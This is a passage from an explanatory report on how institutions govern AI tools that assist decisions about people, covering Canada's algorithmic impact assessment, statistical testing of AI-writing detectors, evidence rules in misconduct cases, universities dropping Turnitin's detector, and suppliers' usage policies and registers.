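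Requiring notices and records for every assisting output can be a real burden. Suppose a university scores 5,000 students each term so that advisers know whom to phone, and an exclusion panel also looks at the scores of 50 of them. If notices and records take 15 minutes per student, a rule that covers every score requires 1,250 hours of work a term, while one that covers only the panel's use requires 12.5. The university might well give up the phone calls to avoid the extra paperwork.

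That is a good reason for the law to regulate how an institution uses a score instead of every score it calculates, but a much weaker reason to exempt the panel whenever someone has reviewed the file. Under California's final rules, a business that appoints a qualified reviewer avoids the duties altogether, and the business itself initially judges whether the review is good enough. The people with the most to lose from a poor review would not receive the notice that might lead them to question it.

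Rules based on use also depend on someone noticing when the use changes. In the Lyon example, the admissions officer went from translating transcripts to marking applicants in a few weeks and never had a reason to call a lawyer. Kupor's model wording for American agencies commits them to revisit their assessment whenever the tool, criteria, workflow or context changes materially, or when tests show that the review is not working. Under that wording, the university in the example would need no new paperwork for the phone calls, but it would need a new assessment on the day the exclusion panel first asked to see the scores.

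## Checks institutions can apply before a tool is used on people

Most of these laws leave it to the institution to notice when a tool meant to assist has become an input to decisions. The institution can notice sooner if it decides in advance what the tool is for and tests it for that use.

### Approving a tool for a named use

Canada's federal government requires its departments to assess an automated system before they use it on anyone, even if an official makes the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment" of human decision-makers, so a department can't avoid the requirement by describing a system's score as advice.

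The department completes the assessment, a questionnaire, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department takes 15% off the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk points, determines the system's impact level. The table combines the score range for each level with requirements from the directive's April 2023 version, which the Secretariat has since amended.

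| Impact level | Share of risk points | Expert reviewers | Who decides each case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Can be the system alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | Can be the system alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

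The department must publish the expert review, or a plain summary of it, before launch. It must also keep the right to test a supplier's software and to let outsiders audit it. Those rights would have helped anyone trying to examine UNAM's proctoring system.

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for safeguards, because the department earns no credit, but it is a flaw for risks, because a product looks safer the less the department knows about it. A system with 95 risk points, or 56% of the possible total, is in level III. If nobody in the department can answer questions worth 12 of those points, the score falls to 83, or 49%, and the system drops to level II, where no person has to make the decision. Good marks for safeguards would also move the system to level II, because they reduce the 95 points by 15%, to about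 81, or 48%.

The directive's best defence against mission creep is a rule that departments must update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, which is close to the regular reassessment Koops proposed. But the rule works only if somebody reports the change. Suppose an official pastes a claimant's letter into a chat assistant and asks whether the story is credible. The directive covers that assessment, but the official has no project to register and is unlikely to stop and answer 106 questions.

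There is little evidence on how well departments comply, and neither the directive nor the guidance on the questionnaire gives a compliance rate. Departments have to publish their assessments, but a missing one could mean that a department broke the rule, decided that it did not apply, or has no such system. Canada launched a public register of AI uses in 2025, so an outsider could now look for registered systems that make or support decisions about people but have no published assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed that departments release assessments and finish peer reviews before launch, which suggests that the earlier rules had let them do so afterwards. The 2023 version of the directive includes both deadlines.

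Many institutions approve a chat assistant for general use instead of for a named use. *Massachusetts Becomes First State to Deploy ChatGPT Across Entire Executive Branch* (Werner, 2026) reports that the state is giving ChatGPT to nearly 40,000 state employees. The state promises a protected environment, privacy oversight and staff training. These are sensible precautions about where the data goes, but they don't establish whether the assistant can judge a benefit claim.

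### Testing the tool on local cases

A supplier's error rate describes the supplier's test cases, so a college that wants to use a detector in misconduct cases needs to know how often it flags honest essays and catches AI-written ones at the cut-off the college will use, for each large group of students. The college also needs to know how many wrong flags remain after its own staff review them. UNAM set no metrics for its proctoring software and had none of these figures.

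The college can start with essays that students wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, or under supervision since. Suppose it runs n of them through the detector and none comes back flagged. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of such a clean result is (1−f)ⁿ. The largest f that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1−f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean essays rule out only rates above 1%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 1% would still mean 100 false flags for every 10,000 honest essays. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the college would need 3,000 essays without a single error. When errors do appear, the limit rises.

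| False flags among 300 honest essays | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The University of Melbourne reports that Turnitin tested its detector on 800,000 papers from before 2019 and found a false positive rate of 0.7%. If that rate held at the college, a test on 300 honest essays would produce about two false flags on average. It would produce none about 12% of the time and six or more only about 2% of the time. A test of this size can't confirm Turnitin's figure, but it could reveal that the detector does much worse on some kinds of writing, such as nursing reflections that follow the same template.

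Small groups are harder to test. If 30 of the 300 essays came from second-language students, finding no errors among those 30 would rule out only error rates above about 10%. The college would need 300 essays from that group to give those students the same assurance as everyone else.

Staff could test how often the detector catches AI-written essays by producing some with chatbots in the ways students do, including asking for a rewrite of their own draft. Turnitin's figure for this detection rate is 84.2%. If the detector caught 84 of 100 such essays, the true rate would probably lie between about 77% and 91%. The college should fix its cut-off before the test, because a cut-off chosen to suit these essays will probably do worse on the next batch.

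Institutions can then test their reviewers with Duolingo's method of planting fake flags. If integrity officers upheld none of 60 fake flags, they would probably uphold fewer than 5% of such flags overall. If the software wrongly flags at most 1% of honest essays, that would mean at most about five wrongful findings per 10,000 honest essays. The real number could be higher, because an honest essay that the software wrongly flags may also look suspicious to the officer.

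An agency that buys an early-warning score can't create test cases, but it can apply the score to an earlier year's records and check which students went on to graduate. The results of either kind of test go out of date because suppliers update their models and students' writing changes as they start using grammar software. A college that has kept its test essays can at least run them again after each update.

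### Rules of evidence

Even a detector with a low error rate will eventually lead to a false accusation. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Casework note* describes how universities in England and Wales should treat an accused student. The university should explain in writing which rule it thinks the student broke and why, and hand over all the relevant evidence, including any detector report, in time for the student to respond. It should weigh the report against other evidence, ask how the student prepared the work, and consider whether a disability or a second language might explain the style. It should then give reasons for its finding and for the penalty.

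One university described in the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) applied almost none of these checks. After Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, the university called the student to a viva, an oral exam on the work, without first sharing its evidence. It found misconduct based on the viva alone, gave the coursework zero and rejected an appeal because "the grounds had not been met". The Office upheld the student's complaint.

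That university had gone beyond the detector score, as the usual rule requires. But the student said a long time had passed since the coursework was due. If so, a poor memory of it is weak evidence about who wrote it. A second piece of evidence adds something only if it would be much rarer in an honest essay that the detector had wrongly flagged than in an AI-written one. If 10% of essays are AI-written and the detector performs as Turnitin reports, a flagged essay has a 93% chance of being AI-written. The other rates in this table are invented.

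| Second piece of evidence | How often in flagged AI essays | How often in falsely flagged honest essays | Chance that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93% |
| Bland expression | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| A source that does not exist | 30% | 1% | 99.7% |

Bland prose may be what misled the detector, so a reader who also notices it adds very little evidence. An invented source is much stronger evidence, though it sometimes has an innocent explanation. In another complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, a postgraduate said they had recorded references wrongly. They produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university gave the false references great weight without explaining why the drafts did not persuade it. It later offered to reconsider the case, and the student accepted.

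Disclosing the evidence to students matters because they can often explain what looks damning to a panel. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes a student, writing in a second language, who told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The university had also never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for students writing in a second language, which testing the tool on different groups of students would have addressed. At the University of Melbourne, students cannot see the detector's percentage or highlighted report in Turnitin, so they depend on staff to share them.

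An appeal needs to be decided by someone other than the person who made the original decision, and Newby did not have that at Adelphi. The English and Welsh ombudsman is fully independent, but few students reach it, and in several of these cases the remedy was for the university to reconsider. The ombudsman says that it still receives few complaints about AI and that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light. Its published cases therefore can't show how often universities get such decisions wrong.

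### Switching detectors off

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, four months after its release. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), the university objected that Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than a day's notice and had not explained in detail how it worked. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before. At the 1% false positive rate Turnitin then claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

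Washington State University made a similar calculation before it cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that the detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and that the university estimated almost 1,500 false flags. Both universities multiplied an assumed rate by their own volume, when they could have measured the rate on their own essays. Washington State's hearing results are more useful. A third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. The boards worked as they should, but those students still had to go through a hearing.

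The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, citing research on detectors' unreliability and bias against second-language writers (studies named in its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). The tests described earlier weaken this case, because the best current products rarely flag human writing. But they don't affect the objections that a lecturer can't check why a detector flagged a text and that a flag doesn't distinguish permitted editing from cheating.

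Curtin University in Western Australia turned off Turnitin's AI detector on 1 January 2026, kept the company's text matching and changed its own assessments. *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* divides the assessments into two lanes. In the first, students take exams, oral tests or practical demonstrations under supervision, and lecturers can ban AI. In the second, students write essays and reports unsupervised, and the guide advises lecturers against banning AI because they can't reliably detect it. Staff may not use other companies' detectors either. In some courses, staff must still be reasonably confident that at least half of the assessment is students' own work.

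The University of New England, also in Australia, followed in February 2026 for a reason that does not depend on accuracy. Its students may use AI freely in learning tasks and take the assessments that verify their learning in controlled settings, so the university no longer needs the indicator. Some British universities are leaving Turnitin altogether, including its similarity reports. Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts.

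A good argument against withdrawing a detector is that lecturers will still suspect students without it, and their suspicions may be less fair. Vanderbilt told staff to compare a suspect essay with the student's earlier work and look for false sources. Checking sources is sound, but comparing style can count against a student who has simply improved. A detector with Turnitin's reported false positive rate would flag 70 of 10,000 honest essays. If lecturers doubted one in 50 of the same essays, they would question 200 students, and these mistakes would probably go unnoticed because universities rarely measure lecturers' error rates.

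This argument is strong against a university that switches off the detector but keeps its take-home essays and its ban on AI. It is much weaker at Curtin or New England, where lecturers usually have no rule to enforce on unsupervised essays. Their approach has other drawbacks, such as more supervised exams for students who live far away or find exam halls difficult, and UNAM is an example of what can happen when a university tries to supervise remotely.

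Curtin may also have made new mission creep possible. Its guide lets lecturers encourage students to use Grammarly Authorship or Turnitin Clarity, which record how a student wrote a piece of work. A student might use one of these tools to reflect on their drafting, and a panel might later read a long pasted paragraph in the record as evidence of cheating. The Canvas logs that Dartmouth used were similarly records the school kept for teaching.

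### What suppliers require and what they can see

The main suppliers of chat assistants revised their rules in autumn 2026. Anthropic's policy, in force since 12 November, requires a qualified reviewer and disclosure to the person concerned for certain recommendations. These include eligibility for public benefits and, in education, ranking applicants, finding academic misconduct, expelling a student, and grading an assessment that determines admission, graduation or a professional licence. The policy bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, including whether to investigate someone, even with a reviewer.

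The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and remains responsible for the result. A misconduct panel that relied on Claude's opinion would have to tell the student that it had used AI. This may be a substantial change, because Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy update* said the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, which probably excluded a university's internal deliberations.

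Anthropic does not require the review for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as granting a benefit, though it may still require the disclosure. Reducing a benefit does not qualify for this exception. The exception is consistent with the earlier calculation that an institution needs less precision to offer help than to take something away.

The policy also excludes "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not itself the final recommendation. Without an exclusion like this, a caseworker would need a formal review every time they used AI to tidy a paragraph. But much of the drift in these cases happened in drafts and summaries. Until the draft described the doll as a strength, the Victorian caseworker could have truthfully said that ChatGPT was helping with a draft.

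OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions without human review. A clarification effective 20 November expressly includes decisions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or access to essential services. The policy does not define review or require anyone to tell the person affected. OpenAI also bans using profiling or personal traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, which would probably rule out using ChatGPT to draw up a list like Pasco County's.

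OpenAI's *Education terms* list "learning assessment" among the permitted uses of a teacher account, so they appear to be less restrictive for teachers than the terms for individual users.

Either company can cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but only if it finds out. A supplier can see a request to mark an essay out of 100, but that request could come from a student practising at home, a lecturer testing the model, or an examiner about to fail someone. The chat may not show whether a qualified person later reviewed the mark or told the student about it. Justin Fox's prompt about the humanities grants would have looked like a question about project descriptions. The people affected can't easily enforce the rules either, since they usually don't know which product, if any, the institution used.

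Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. The requirement to register applications ended on 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI switched to monitoring for violations. It still requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, so a supplier can approve specific uses when it thinks the risk justifies the work. Doing the same for every school and welfare office would be far harder, and the supplier would still know less about each one than its staff do.

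### Registers, logs and blocks

A public register lists the AI systems that an institution knows it uses. In April 2026 the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses, 70% more than in the last list under President Biden, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government*. One listed system scans grant applications to a federal children's agency and flags those out of line with the administration's policies. Given the humanities case, the public should hear about such a use before anyone loses a grant.

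But most entries are only a sentence long, and agencies apply the label "high impact" inconsistently. The grant-scanning system does not have that label, so the agency does not have to consult the public. A register also depends on someone submitting an entry. It would not have included the Victorian caseworker's use of ChatGPT or, most likely, the Copilot search in Birmingham, because neither employer had approved the use.

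Blocking access prevents the most casual unapproved use, as the two-year order in Victoria was meant to do. If the network records attempts to open blocked pages, managers can also see how much demand there is. An office where forty people a day try to reach ChatGPT probably has a writing task that takes too long, and its managers could find out which one and test a tool for it. A block doesn't stop staff from using AI on their own phones, and it can miss assistants built into search engines and office software.

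Network logs show who visited a chatbot but usually not what they asked. An institution that supplies its own assistant could keep the prompts and have someone read a sample, looking for requests to judge a named person. It should tell staff about this, since their half-formed questions may otherwise be used in disciplinary cases without warning. By the 3/n rule, if none of 300 randomly chosen prompts asks for such a judgment, the true share could still be 1%. If 40,000 employees each send ten prompts a week, that would be 4,000 such requests a week.
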